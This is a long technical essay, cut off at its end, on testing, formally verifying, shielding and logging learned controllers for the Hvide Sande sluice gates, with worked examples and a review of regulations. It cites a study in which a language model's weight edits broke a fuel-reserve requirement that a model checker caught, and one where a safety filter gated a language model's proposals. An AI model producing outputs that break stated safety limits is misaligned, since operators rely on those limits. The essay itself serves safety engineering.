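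A hypothetical controller had to learn requirement S.3, which is to keep the gates shut when the fjord and sea levels differ by more than 1 m. The tester holds the fjord at 0.20 m and the wind at 10 m/s and lowers the sea. The controller opens 14 gates at a difference of 0.60 m and shuts them at 1.20 m. It must switch somewhere between these two differences, so the tester tries the midpoint and keeps the half where the controller still acts differently at each end.

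| Query | Difference in level | Action | The switch lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 m | 14 gates | 0.900 and 1.200 m |
| 2 | 1.050 m | 14 gates | 1.050 and 1.200 m |
| 3 | 1.125 m | Shut | 1.050 and 1.125 m |
| 4 | 1.088 m | Shut | 1.050 and 1.088 m |
| 5 | 1.069 m | 14 gates | 1.069 and 1.088 m |
| 6 | 1.078 m | 14 gates | 1.078 and 1.088 m |

The second query already proves that the controller violates S.3. The remaining four measure the size of the violation, about 8 cm. Each further query halves the interval that contains the switch, so four more would locate it to within a millimetre.

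To map the whole switching surface, the tester repeats this search at other fjord levels and wind speeds. With 26 levels and 30 wind speeds, there are 780 lines to search, and each takes eight queries, including the two at its ends. That makes 6,240 queries, compared with almost 48,000 for trying every centimetre. Each query takes little compute because it gets a single action from the policy and doesn't simulate three days. Engineers can then plot the surface next to the written limit.

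The two surfaces should differ slightly, because the controller acts on gauge readings while the limit applies to the real water levels. If the sea gauge is off by 15 cm, as the real one was for part of 2017, a controller that switches at a reading of 1.00 m may leave the gates open at a real difference of 1.15 m. To respect the limit despite such an error, it has to switch at a reading of 0.85 m. Switching much earlier than that would waste chances to drain the fjord.

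Bisection finds one switch per line and can miss others. Suppose the controller also opens the gates between 1.42 and 1.47 m, perhaps because training never included differences in that range. A tester who starts from 1.20 and 2.00 m has nothing to bisect, because the controller shuts the gates at both points. A sweep in 10 cm steps would also miss the range, while one in 5 cm steps would hit it at 1.45 m. If nothing else is known about the policy, no finite number of queries can rule out a narrower range.

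### Proving that the gates stay shut

A proof covers the states between the queries as well. Written as a property of the policy $\sigma$, S.3 becomes

$$\text{for every state } s:\quad |h_f - h_s| > 1\text{ m} \;\Rightarrow\; \sigma(s) = 0 \text{ gates}$$

In their list of requirements, Kristjansen and colleagues write that the gates close when the difference is "above 1 m", but in their explanation they write "1 m or more". The two versions differ only at exactly one metre, which hardly matters for operating the gates, but verifying the rule requires choosing one of them.

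The proof is short for the real fjord controller because S.3 is a guard in the program. An inspector only has to read the condition that shuts the gates and confirm that nothing bypasses it. A controller that learned S.3 takes more work to check. If it is a decision tree that compares readings with constants, each leaf covers a box of states, and the inspector checks every leaf that opens a gate. For instance, a leaf that opens 14 gates when the fjord is between 0.10 and 0.20 m and the sea is between 0.90 and 1.15 m breaks the requirement, because the levels differ by 1.05 m at one corner of the box.

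A neural network has no such boxes, so a verifier calculates limits on its output over a whole region. The following network is invented and much smaller than a real one. Its only input is the difference $d$ in metres. It has two neurons of the most common type, called *ReLU*, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged:

$$n_1 = \max(0,\, d), \qquad n_2 = \max(0,\, d - 0.5), \qquad y = 0.2 + n_1 - 3\,n_2$$

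The controller opens all 14 gates if $y$ is positive and shuts them otherwise. The verifier has to show that $y$ is never positive when $d$ lies between 1 m and 3 m, taking 3 m as the largest difference that can occur. It calculates an upper bound on $y$ from the largest possible $n_1$ and the smallest possible $n_2$. If the bound is positive, the verifier splits the range in half and repeats the calculation on each half.

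| Range of $d$ | Largest $n_1$ | Smallest $n_2$ | Upper bound on $y$ | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 m | 3 | 0.5 | 1.7 | Undecided |
| 2 to 3 m | 3 | 1.5 | −1.3 | Shut |
| 1 to 2 m | 2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | Undecided |
| 1.5 to 2 m | 2 | 1 | −0.8 | Shut |
| 1 to 1.5 m | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | Undecided |
| 1.25 to 1.5 m | 1.5 | 0.75 | −0.55 | Shut |
| 1 to 1.25 m | 1.25 | 0.5 | −0.05 | Shut |

The four ranges marked "Shut" cover 1 m to 3 m, so the property holds for every real number in that interval. The first bound was too high because it combined $n_1$ at 3 m with $n_2$ at 1 m, which can't happen at the same time.

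Tracking how each neuron depends on the input avoids this waste. Both neurons are positive throughout the region, so $y = 0.2 + d - 3(d - 0.5) = 1.7 - 2d$, which is at most −0.3, and the verifier doesn't need to split the region. In a larger network, some neurons are positive in one part of the region and zero in another. The verifier encloses the output of each of these neurons between two straight lines. If the resulting bound is too loose, it splits the region or treats a neuron's positive and zero cases separately. This combination is called *bound propagation with branch and bound*.

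### What verifiers could handle in 2026

Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, an early milestone, in 2017. It extended a standard method for solving linear equations and inequalities to ReLU neurons, and considered a neuron's two cases separately only when necessary. The main test was ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. ACAS Xu has 45 networks with 300 neurons each, so there are up to $2^{300}$ combinations of cases per network. Some of the original checks took seconds, others took days, and some never finished.

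ACAS Xu has since become a routine benchmark. The 2026 competition included 186 ACAS Xu problems, with 116 seconds allowed for each. The regular track had 3,373 problems, from small controllers to image classifiers with millions of weights. The winner, α,β-CROWN, which combines bound propagation with branch and bound, solved 3,164 (94%) within the time limits. The control problems were small, and one set had between two and six state variables. The fjord policy has only five inputs, so these tools should be able to verify properties of a single decision for a small network doing the same job.

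A verifier is a program and can have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or reported a violation without a valid example. The winner had one such case, two others had 94 and 58, and an unfinished tool had 955, at least partly because of a late bug. Ladner and colleagues list none for the runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers wrote mostly with an AI coding assistant in two months. The organisers can check a reported violation by running the network on the offending input. A claim that no violation exists is harder to check, and the organisers want future tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check. Until then, an operator could run two independently written verifiers on the same property.

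Rounding also causes problems near the boundary. Many verifiers model exact arithmetic, but a computer rounds at every step, and the result can depend on the order of the calculations. An input extremely close to the boundary can therefore count as a violation on one machine but not on another. The margin that a gate controller needs for gauge errors is far larger than these differences, so it covers them too.

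### From one decision to three days

S.3 as written covers one decision at a time. Proving it doesn't guarantee that the gates are shut whenever the real difference exceeds 1 m, because the controller acts only every ten minutes. The simplified tide in the clock example moves by up to 2.6 cm in that time. If the difference is 0.99 m when the controller opens the gates, it can reach 1.02 m before the next decision.

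S.1 can't be proved from single decisions, because an overflow builds up over hundreds of them. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) distinguishes verifying that a network satisfies a property from verifying a control loop, where the property concerns the physical system. It lists three open problems: scale, the limited range of properties that can be expressed, and building correct models of the environment.

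König, Marton and colleagues (2026), in *VESPA*, verify the whole loop for controllers that are decision trees. Their program follows a set of states instead of a single one:

1. Start with a box that contains all possible starting states.
2. Cut the box along the tree's thresholds, so that each piece has one action.
3. Move each piece forward by one step with the equations of the physical system, and draw a new box around the result.
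4. Drop any box that lies inside another with the same action.
5. Check whether any box reaches a forbidden state. If none does, go back to step 2.

Suppose the fjord's level in January is between 0.10 and 0.12 m, the sea is at −0.10 m, and a decision tree opens 14 gates above 0.11 m and none below. In ten minutes, levels in the lower half of that range rise by 0.2 mm and levels in the upper half fall by about 1 mm. This gives two overlapping ranges, 0.1002 to 0.1102 m and 0.1089 to 0.1190 m. Both contain the 0.11 m threshold, so both must be split again at the next step. Uncertainty about the sea level would widen every range.

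The boxes are slightly too big, so a "safe" verdict is a proof within the model, but an "unsafe" one may be a false alarm. König and colleagues tested trees that had almost perfect scores at balancing a pole on a cart. None passed verification for the full 200 steps, and for one the proof covered only 27. Its high score was not enough to show that it was safe, although the pole did not necessarily fall at step 28. Retraining the trees on the states that led to violations raised the average proven length from 64 steps to at least 93. In a second task, driving an underpowered car out of a valley, the same method turned an unsafe policy into one that provably reaches the goal in 53 of 60 attempts. At ten minutes per step, 200 steps would be about 33 hours, less than half of the fjord controller's three days.

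These proofs assume that the physical system is deterministic. When chance matters, as with boat arrivals, *probabilistic model checking* can calculate the probability of failure. Starting from the initial state, it looks up the policy's action, adds each possible next state and its probability, and repeats this for every new state until no more appear. It then solves for the probability of ever reaching a failure. This method can calculate a failure probability of $10^{-5}$ without running 300,000 trials, but the result depends on the transition probabilities that the engineers entered, and the model must have a finite number of states.

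Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, used this method on small policy networks with weights written by a language model. One policy had to meet a fuel reserve requirement. When the language model edited the weights to match a list of optimal actions more closely, agreement rose to 98.4%, but the policy now broke the requirement. The model checker detected the violation, and one round of corrections removed it.

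### Properties that nobody wrote

As critics of formal verification often point out, a proof covers only the property someone thought to write. A verifier could have proved that the Maeslant barrier obeys the first version of its harbour rule, even though a barrier obeying that rule might never close. At Hvide Sande, a controller that always keeps every gate shut satisfies both S.2 and S.3, so a proof of those two requirements would certify a useless controller.

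Engineers can test a list of properties before relying on it. They write several obviously bad controllers, such as one that never opens the gates and one that moves them by time of day alone, and check that each violates at least one property. If a bad controller satisfies every property, the list has a gap. The test can reveal gaps only for the kinds of bad behaviour that somebody thinks of.

Directed search requires testers to anticipate fewer failures. REGUARD found Park's tendency to use slow servers without anyone writing a property about them, because the search only compared total rewards. But it can't find a failure that doesn't affect the reward. The fjord's cost function doesn't include salinity, so the search would never report a loss of salinity, however severe.

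A map of the switching surface can help here, because it doesn't depend on a property or a reward. A guard who has never written down a rule about salinity may still notice that the controller lets in sea water on days when no experienced person would. A map can't show every combination of inputs, so it works best for two or three at a time.

A proof is worth the effort for a hard physical limit like S.3, because the limit is easy to state and a single violation could break a gate. The safe range in S.1 depends on the weather and on a rough model of the water, so operators will probably learn more from a search for bad storms than from a proof that assumes a flat fjord.

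## What to record for each decision

Tests and proofs apply to the policy that engineers examined, and at Hvide Sande a different one could be in force six hours later. Anyone who asks afterwards why the gates opened needs a record of that particular decision. A good test of the record is *replay*: a third party runs the stored policy on the recorded inputs and gets the same action. If the record for time $t$ contains the inputs $x_t$, the policy version $v_t$ and the action $a_t$ that the policy chose, then

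$$\sigma_{v_t}(x_t) = a_t \quad \text{for every } t$$

The fjord policy suits this test because it is deterministic and memoryless. The record would also have to contain the random numbers if a policy chose at random, and the contents of its memory if it had one.

Small omissions can make a replay fail. The invented controller from the 03:10 example opens 14 gates only when the fjord is below 0.10 m. Suppose it receives a reading of 0.0996 m and opens them, but the log rounds to the nearest centimetre. The replay then uses 0.10 m and opens only one gate. The log therefore has to store the numbers exactly as the controller received them, after any filtering or averaging.

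### The fields of a record

Replaying a decision requires only the inputs, the policy version and the action. The replay will match the record even if a reading was faulty or a jammed gate never carried out the order, so the other fields cover those cases.

| Field | What an auditor can check with it |
|---|---|
| Inputs as received | Whether the policy chooses the same action again |
| Sensor status | Whether a reading was old, uncalibrated or filled in by software |
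| Forecast version | Which weather the policy had prepared for |
| Policy version | Which of the year's policies made the choice |
| Scores of all actions | Whether the choice was clear or almost a tie |
| Distance to the decision boundary | Whether a plausible sensor error would have changed the action |
| Shield verdict | Whether a shield, a separate component that blocks or replaces dangerous actions, stepped in |
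| Operator action | Whether a person confirmed or overruled the choice |
| Measured gate position | Whether the gates did what the command said |

A complete record for 03:10 might look like this, with invented values:

```
record            2027-01892
time              14 January 2027, 03:10:00
inputs            fjord 0.0600 m, sea 0.1600 m, sea higher: yes,
                  wind 9.00 m/s, boat: no
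sensor status     all working; oldest reading 40 seconds;
                  sea gauge last calibrated 2 October 2026
gates before      1 open
forecast          issued 14 January, 00:00
policy            2027-0053, in force since 03:04, hash 7c1e...
options allowed   0, 1 or 14 gates
scores (cost)     0 gates: 851    1 gate: 842    14 gates: 829
policy's action   14 gates
boundary          0.67 sensor errors away (sea 10 cm lower)
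shield            approved
operator          no action; guard on call
command sent      14 gates
gates measured    13 open, gate 9 shut (03:14)
previous record   hash e90b...
```

The policy had been in force for only six minutes. An auditor can run the 03:10 readings through the previous policy, 2027-0052. If that policy would have left one gate open, the gates opened because of the new policy and not because of a change in the water or wind. The auditor would then compare the two forecasts.

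The scores show that the choice was close. Opening 14 gates scored 13 better than opening one, a difference smaller than the penalty for a single gate change. UPPAAL STRATEGO's decision tree gives only the best action for each state, so engineers would have to save the scores separately. The boundary field uses the scale of possible sensor errors from the earlier example, and a value below 1 means a faulty gauge could have caused the opening. The last measurement shows that gate 9 stayed shut, which a replay would not reveal.

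### 52,560 decisions and 1,460 policies

One decision every ten minutes makes 52,560 records a year. The example record has about 1,000 characters, so a year of them would take up about 53 MB. Relearning every six hours produces 1,460 policies a year, which would need another 1.5 GB at an assumed 1 MB each. The total is under 2 GB a year, so operators have little reason to keep only a sample.

The decisions are much harder to review because each policy makes only 36 of them before the next one replaces it. An auditor who examines a policy from 30 days ago will learn little about today's, because the system has replaced its policy 120 times since then.

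Operators should store the policies rather than rely on recreating them. Retraining a year's policies, with three controllers each time, would take 4,380 hours, or half a year of computing, and might not produce the same policies because learning involves random choices. Each stored policy needs a label with its forecast, starting water levels, cost weights, random seed, and the versions of the digital twin and the learning software. With these, an auditor can investigate why two successive policies differ.

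#### Approval after retraining

Approving 1,460 policies by hand is impractical because, at an hour each, it would take most of a working year. Sampling doesn't help much. Even if 60 randomly chosen policies have no faults, almost 5% of all the policies could still have one, or about 70 a year.

The owner can instead approve the training procedure and let software test every policy it produces. For the fjord, the software could check each leaf of the tree against the one-metre limit and run the policy through 1,000 stored storms, which would take about ten minutes. It could also compare the new policy's actions with the old one's in a fixed set of states, and call an engineer if too many differ. If the new policy fails, the old one stays in control. But the old policy's forecast covers only three days, so after several failures in a row the operator needs another way to run the gates.

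Other changes should reopen the approval itself. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Control and NERC CIP*, an article by a consultancy for electricity companies, lists seven kinds of change along with the evidence to keep for each. Five of them translate easily to a sluice:

| Change | Example at a sluice | Evidence to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | A program that advised the guards starts moving the gates | Old and new permissions, test results |
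| Connected data | A new gauge becomes an input | Connection diagram, calibration record |
| Model version | Engineers change the cost weights or the digital twin | Version, date, test results, plan for going back |
| Supplier's features | The weather service changes its forecast model | Supplier's notice, comparison of policies trained on both forecasts |
| Software update | A new release of the learning software | Source, hash, installation tests |

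A change at the weather service is easy to overlook because its forecasts would still arrive every six hours in the same format. They could nevertheless lead to different policies without anyone at the sluice requesting a change. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* describes the same problem on the American grid, where a supplier's model update can alter an AI tool's behaviour without affecting any configuration details that utilities must track.

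#### Protection against tampering

After a flood, the people who hold the log may have an interest in changing it. Operators can make changes visible with a *hash*, a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a file and that changes completely if a single character does. Each record's hash also covers the previous one:

$$h_t = H(r_t \,\|\, h_{t-1})$$

Here $r_t$ is the record, $H$ is the hash function, and $\|$ joins two pieces of text. If somebody alters a record, its hash no longer matches, and neither does any later one. Somebody with full access could recalculate the whole chain, so the operator should send the latest hash to an outsider every day. The chain can't detect a reading that was already false when it entered the log.

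*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), adds two useful precautions for operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment. The first is to send data out of the control network by one-way transfer, so an attacker can't use the log server to reach the gates. The second is to log the AI system under its own identity, separate from those of people and other machines. If the controller at Hvide Sande used one of the guards' accounts, nobody could tell whether the controller or the guard had opened a gate.

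### What the log can reveal

An operator can look for *drift*, a gradual loss of accuracy, by comparing the twin's predictions with the levels that followed. Suppose the errors in its six-hour predictions of the fjord level normally average zero, with a standard deviation of 0.5 cm. With four predictions a day, the average error over a week should stay within about 0.3 cm of zero, which is three standard deviations of the weekly average. A weekly average of 0.4 cm would indicate a problem, such as more water from the streams than the twin assumes, even if no single error stood out. This calculation treats the errors as independent, but errors in the same wet week probably aren't, so a real alarm limit should be wider.

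Clusters of decisions near the boundary show where the controller depends on a sensor's accuracy. In the clock example, the simplified tide swings 30 cm above and below the fjord, and a controller could open the gates whenever the sea is lower. If the sea gauge can be off by 15 cm, a third of that controller's decisions, or 48 a day, are within one sensor error of the boundary. With a gauge accurate to 1 cm, about three a day are. This count can help an owner decide whether a better gauge is worth the money.

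A log also lets operators assess a fault they discover late. Nielsen's corrections to the 2017 sea gauge readings, published in 2023, covered about five and a half months. A controller running throughout that time would have made around 23,000 decisions using wrong readings. With a full log, an engineer could correct the readings, replay every decision and list those that change. The engineer would then know where to look, but not how much damage the fault did, because each changed action would also have altered later water levels. Estimating the damage would require the digital twin.

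Disagreements between guards and the controller can point to unwritten rules. If guards mostly overrule it when it lets in sea water after a week of calm weather, they may be worried about salinity. The absence of an override is weaker evidence, since a guard is on site for only 11 hours a day and may not see what happens at night. Operators could ask guards to record their own choice at randomly chosen times, before they see the controller's.

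Engineers can also use the logged inputs and the stored policy to calculate the probes and counterfactuals described earlier, long after the event.

### What was never measured

Even a perfect log contains only what the system measured. Peng (2026), in *Measurement-Access Risk Frontiers for Autonomous Scientific Control*, puts a number on the consequences. The paper is about automated laboratories, but its central result applies to any controller. Let $T$ be the quantity that matters and $Y$ everything on record before the controller acts. For any action $a(Y)$ that aims to match $T$,

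$$\mathbb{E}\big[(T - a(Y))^2\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\big[(T - \mathbb{E}[T \mid Y])^2\big]$$

The right-hand side is the error that remains after the best possible use of the record. A larger network or longer training can't reduce it. The same limit applies to an auditor who tries to estimate $T$ from the log.

For example, suppose the controller at Hvide Sande lets in sea water when the wind is 9 m/s. In half of these cases the water mixes well and the salinity at a certain spot settles at 8‰. In the other half it settles at 5‰, below the required 6‰, and nothing in the log distinguishes the two. The estimate with the lowest mean squared error is 6.5‰, which is wrong by 1.5‰ every time, so that error is 2.25.

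Suppose a cheap sensor correctly identifies mixing as good or bad 90% of the time. The best estimate becomes 7.7‰ or 5.3‰, depending on the signal, and the mean squared error falls by 64%, to 0.81. Peng shows that the reduction always equals the average squared change in the best estimate, here 1.2² = 1.44. Even a perfectly accurate thermometer would not reduce the error if temperature were unrelated to mixing.

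The timing of measurements also matters. Peng simulates a controller that must cancel a hidden force but receives only an object's position. When the force changes direction quickly, the controller can't infer it in time, but an additional noisy signal recovers part of the missing information. At Hvide Sande, the controller would make 1,008 decisions between weekly salinity measurements. Weekly data can help an auditor notice a long decline in salinity, but it can't improve decisions already made.

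Sometimes the system has the information but doesn't pass it to the controller. Kristjansen and colleagues apply a penalty of 20 each time the controller changes the gate setting, but the current setting isn't among its inputs, so those inputs don't show whether opening 14 gates would count as a change. Adding the current setting as an input would require no new sensor.

Peng turns the result into an audit that engineers can do before installation. They define the target, list the variables available before each action, estimate the remaining error, and calculate how much each possible new sensor would reduce it. If no affordable sensor is good enough, they slow the system down or restrict what it may do. At the sluice, they might let in large amounts of sea water only after a guard has taken a sample. The theorem assumes squared errors and a controller that knows the true probabilities,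 so real controllers do worse than the limit. Engineers also have to suspect that a variable matters before they can test a sensor for it. Peng notes that laboratory workers often react to features of a sample, such as colour or texture, that nobody has recorded as data. A field for the guards' remarks in each decision record would preserve some of this kind of knowledge at a sluice.

### Legal duties and standards

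The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires logs for "high-risk" systems. A *provider* develops such a system or has it developed, and a *deployer* uses it. An authority that builds its own controller and puts it into service is both provider and deployer.

| Provision | Duty |
|---|---|
| Article 12 | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| Article 19 | The provider keeps the logs under its control for at least six months |
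| Article 26 | The deployer monitors the system and also keeps the logs under its control for at least six months |

Article 12 requires logs that help people identify risks and monitor the system, but it prescribes specific fields only for remote biometric identification. A gate controller could therefore comply without passing the replay test. Six months is also a short time to keep logs for infrastructure. Nielsen's findings about the 2017 gauge came six years later, and in 2021 the courts were still examining the decisions made at Wivenhoe Dam in January 2011.

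These duties don't apply yet because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include critical infrastructure, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws.

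The critical-infrastructure category covers only safety components in the management of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A learned ramp signal or grid breaker could qualify. The sluice at Hvide Sande is probably outside the category, because it drains a fjord and keeps out the sea but doesn't supply water. Whether a controller is a "safety component" is also debatable. The Act's definition, as adopted in 2024, includes components whose failure endangers people or property, which fits a gate controller. But recital 55 describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that protect it without being necessary for it to function, which fits a shield better than the controller that runs the gates every day.

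For systems that keep learning, Article 43 allows an approach like the one described above for retrained policies. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements. Changes that the provider specified in advance and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial. Relearning with each forecast could be exempt on this basis, but new cost weights probably wouldn't be unless the provider had planned for them.

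Standards will add detail on what to record. ISO/IEC 24970 covers what AI systems should be able to log and includes an information model for the logged events, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*. National bodies voted on the draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025), between November 2025 and February 2026. Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) reported on 5 June that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached the final-draft stage and that a related European standard, prEN 18229-1, was at the earlier enquiry stage. The project page of DIN, the German standards body, *Artificial intelligence*, now refers to the international text as ISO/IEC 24970:2026 without a draft label, which suggests that it is finished, but still labels the European version a final draft.

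CISA's guidance recommends logging the inputs and outputs of AI components, with timestamps, so that investigators can trace decisions. The guidance is voluntary, and agencies from seven countries, not including Denmark, wrote it. Its worked example is a read-only program that predicts when machines need maintenance, a much simpler case than a controller that moves gates. CISA also warns that current international AI standards mostly address office and business computing, and that auditors may find AI decisions hard to trace.

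In the United States, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) audits electricity companies against mandatory security standards. On 13 October, it published a staff report on its 2026 audits. According to Ampyx Cyber's *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings*, auditors found that AI tools were increasingly embedded in the networks these standards cover and were generally under control, though companies handled the tools' access differently. The tools FERC names are ChatGPT, Google Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot, which don't switch breakers. The report creates no new standard, so it doesn't require anyone to log a learned controller's decisions.

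FERC also found that some generator operators had each rated their own systems as low-impact, even though one control centre monitored and controlled all their plants and together they belonged in a higher category. FERC didn't attribute this to AI, but a similar problem would arise if one supplier's controller ran 20 pumping stations, because the log of any single station would understate what a faulty policy could do. The supplier would need a shared list of which policy was in force at each station and when.

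## Safety filters, abstention and operators

The action that a policy chooses may not be the one that the gates carry out. A shield can replace it, and an operator can overrule the result. The *effective decision* is the action that finally reaches the gate. For a state $s$,

$$a_{eff}(s) = \begin{cases} o & \text{if an operator orders } o \\ \sigma(s) & \text{if nobody does and } \sigma(s) \in \nu(s) \\ f(s) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

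where $\sigma$ is the policy, $\nu(s)$ is the set of actions the shield allows, and $f(s)$ is its substitute for a blocked action.

An audit of the policy alone can be too harsh or too lenient. In the earlier bisection example, a hypothetical controller kept 14 gates open up to a level difference of about 1.08 m. A shield that shuts the gates above 1 m would prevent this fault from affecting the gates. A controller can also have a clean record only because a shield kept replacing its bad choices. If the owner later loosens the shield, that record is no guide to what the gates will do.

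The formula lets operators overrule the shield, which is a design choice. For the one-metre limit, the shield should probably bind the guards too, because a person can break a gate as easily as a program can. For the fjord's safe range, a guard who sees water rising at one end may have better information than a shield whose calculations treat the surface as flat.

### How to compute a shield

The fjord model already blocks some actions, but only on the basis of current readings, so it can't prevent a flood that builds up over many hours. Kristjansen and colleagues list a shield against such floods as future work. Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *Uppaal Coshy*, describe a program from the same university that computes shields automatically:

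1. Divide the possible states into small cells and keep those that lie entirely within the safe range.
2. For each cell and action, simulate what can happen before the next decision.
3. Remove every cell that has no action guaranteed to end in a remaining cell.
4. Repeat step 3 until no more cells drop out.
5. In each remaining cell, allow only the actions that are guaranteed to end in a remaining cell.

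The result is the largest set $W$ of safe states from which some action always leads back into $W$. The controller can choose any of the allowed actions.

In a simplified example, the sea outside a fjord will be low for six hours and then high for 24. Every six hours, the controller either shuts all 14 gates or opens them all, and it has to keep them shut while the sea is high. Streams raise the fjord by between 0 and 2 cm every six hours. When the sea is low, opening the gates lowers the fjord by 5 cm in that time, not counting the streams. The calculation starts at the end of the forecast and works backwards.

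| Hours from now | Highest level from which the fjord can be sure to stay in range |
|---|---|
| 30 | 0.25 m |
| 24 | 0.23 m |
| 18 | 0.21 m |
| 12 | 0.19 m |
| 6 | 0.17 m |
| 0 | 0.20 m, if all 14 gates open now |

The lower limit matters too. Below 0.05 m, opening the gates could drain the fjord past 0.00 m if the streams bring nothing. For the decision at hour 0, this gives the following shield:

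| Fjord level now | Allowed actions |
|---|---|
| 0.00 m to just under 0.05 m | Shut |
| 0.05 to 0.15 m | Shut or open 14 gates |
| Just over 0.15 m to 0.20 m | Open 14 gates |
| Just over 0.20 m to 0.25 m | None is guaranteed to be safe |

At 0.22 m the fjord's water level is still in range, but no action can guarantee that it stays there. A check of the current level alone would not detect this risk.

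The shield is only as reliable as its model of the water. The digital twin assumes an average January inflow, which raises the fjord by 0.64 cm in six hours. A shield computed from that average would let the controller keep the gates shut at 0.20 m. If the streams then raised the fjord by 2 cm every six hours, it would reach 0.30 m.

Brorholt and colleagues' program can also miss a rare outcome and allow an action that it should block, because it tests only a sample of the states in each cell and, where chance plays a part, simulates only some of the possible outcomes. More samples make this less likely, and the researchers check the finished shield with separate simulations, but these measures provide only statistical evidence that the shield is safe, not proof.

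Engineers can add a shield before or after training. Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023) compared the two in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* and got better results when the controller trained with the shield in place. A shield added afterwards interferes with a policy that never learned to work around it. The study also shows that a penalty is a poor replacement for a shield. The researchers trained a controller to keep a ball bouncing, with a penalty of 1 for each hit and 1,000 for letting the ball stop bouncing, and the resulting policy was still unsafe.

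Training with a shield makes it harder to audit the policy alone. The learner never tries the blocked actions, so it doesn't learn to avoid them. An auditor who runs the policy without its shield may find alarming choices that the shield would block in operation.

### A stormwater pond near Aarhus

Goorden, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Safe and Optimal Control Strategies for Storm Water Detention Ponds*, apply this idea to a simulation of a real pond in Denmark. The pond collects rain from nearby streets and releases it into a stream. It must not overflow, but the water should stay in it long enough for dirt to settle. The controller can set the outlet valve to one of three positions once an hour. They describe a method that first finds all safe strategies and then learns which one lets the most dirt settle.

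They compared the learned controller with the pond's existing fixed outlet, using rainfall from three days in September 2019. Levels are measured from the pond's permanent water level, and the pond overflows at 300 cm.

| Starting level | Fixed outlet | Learned controller |
|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | Baseline for settling cost | 18% lower settling cost |
| 100 cm | Overflowed in one of ten plotted runs | No overflow, but 22% higher settling cost |
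| 150 cm | Not reported | The software found no safe strategy |

The 22% is the trade-off for safety in this case, because the controller kept the pond low to leave room for rain. The researchers suggest treating the 150 cm result as a warning. If the software reports that no safe strategy exists, the operator can open the outlet fully or alert people downstream.

However, according to a footnote, the no-overflow condition was part of the same query as the learning. The experiment therefore doesn't test a separately computed shield. Combining the two also weakens the warning, because the software may fail to find a safe strategy even when one exists.

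### Explaining what a shield blocks

If a shield makes the safety-relevant choices, operators need to understand the shield as well as the policy. Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, sort states by the risk of a future violation:

- *Safe*: every action keeps the risk below a chosen threshold.
- *Critical*: some actions do and others don't.
- *Dangerous*: every action exceeds the threshold, but nothing has gone wrong yet.
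- *Unsafe*: the violation has already happened.

In the fjord example, levels between 0.05 and 0.15 m are safe, levels below 0.05 m or between 0.15 and 0.20 m are critical, and levels above 0.20 m are dangerous. In a dangerous state, Rieder and colleagues' shield allows only the action with the lowest risk.

They explain the shield with three kinds of tree. The first sorts the current state into one of the four groups. If the state is critical or dangerous, a second tree gives the allowed actions. For a blocked action, a third tree shows the likely sequences of events that lead to a violation. In one example, a robot moves across a slippery grid with holes. The third tree shows routes into a hole with a combined probability of 0.08, which is over the threshold of 0.075, so the shield blocks the move.

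The largest shield Rieder and colleagues tested was for a car on a three-lane road and had 232,216 entries. As a single decision tree, it had 555 nodes. When they split it into a first tree and a set of second trees, the first had 57 nodes and the second ones averaged about 45 each, so a reader needs roughly 100 nodes to explain one situation. The gain was much smaller elsewhere; for a simpler road, the single tree had only seven nodes to begin with. They haven't yet tested the explanations on users, and the trees don't show why the policy picked one allowed action over another.

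### What intervention counts reveal

The number of blocked actions can be a misleading measure of how bad a controller is, as Rosenthal (2026) shows in *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*. The study simulates a distillation column, which separates a mixture of two liquids. Every five minutes, a language model proposes purity targets for the two products, and conventional controllers adjust the flows to reach them.

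A safety filter checks each proposal first. It copies the simulated plant, runs the copy 30 minutes ahead with the proposed targets, and compares the result with nine limits. If the copy breaks a limit, the filter blocks the proposal and uses the last accepted targets instead.

The filter blocked 590 of 1,839 proposals, or 32%. A maximum purity limit of 0.99 for the top product triggered 534 of these blocks. The plant's target was also exactly 0.99, and the conventional controllers normally settled 0.00004 to 0.0006 above target, which was enough to break the limit.

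Sorting the same 590 blocks by their effect gives a different picture:

| Effect of the block | Number |
|---|---|
| Replaced a proposal that was off target with the plant's proper target | 318 |
| Replaced the proper target with itself | 221 |
| Ended the run, because there was no earlier accepted target to use | 51 |

More than a third of the interventions changed nothing, but more than half were useful, even though a badly placed limit caused most blocks. Fifty of the 51 ended runs came from a single operating point, where the language model had behaved well without the filter. The filter rejected the plant's own target at the first step every time. A shield computed by the cell method avoids this kind of dead end within its model, because every remaining cell has at least one allowed action.

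The hand-written baseline rules at Hvide Sande have a similar flaw, because they drain the fjord to the edge of its safe range. A shield with the same limit would intervene repeatedly, and the number of interventions would make the rules look far more dangerous than they are. Rosenthal's first suggestion is to move the target inside the limit by more than the usual overshoot.

The distillation study also contains a case where the filter effectively made the decisions. In three of the five test scenarios at the normal operating point, the filter blocked 11 of 12 proposals in every run and used the plant's target instead. All ten repetitions gave identical results because the language model had no influence after the first step. An auditor reading the model's stated reasons for later steps would have been reading text that had no effect on the results.

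#### A drift that the filter contained

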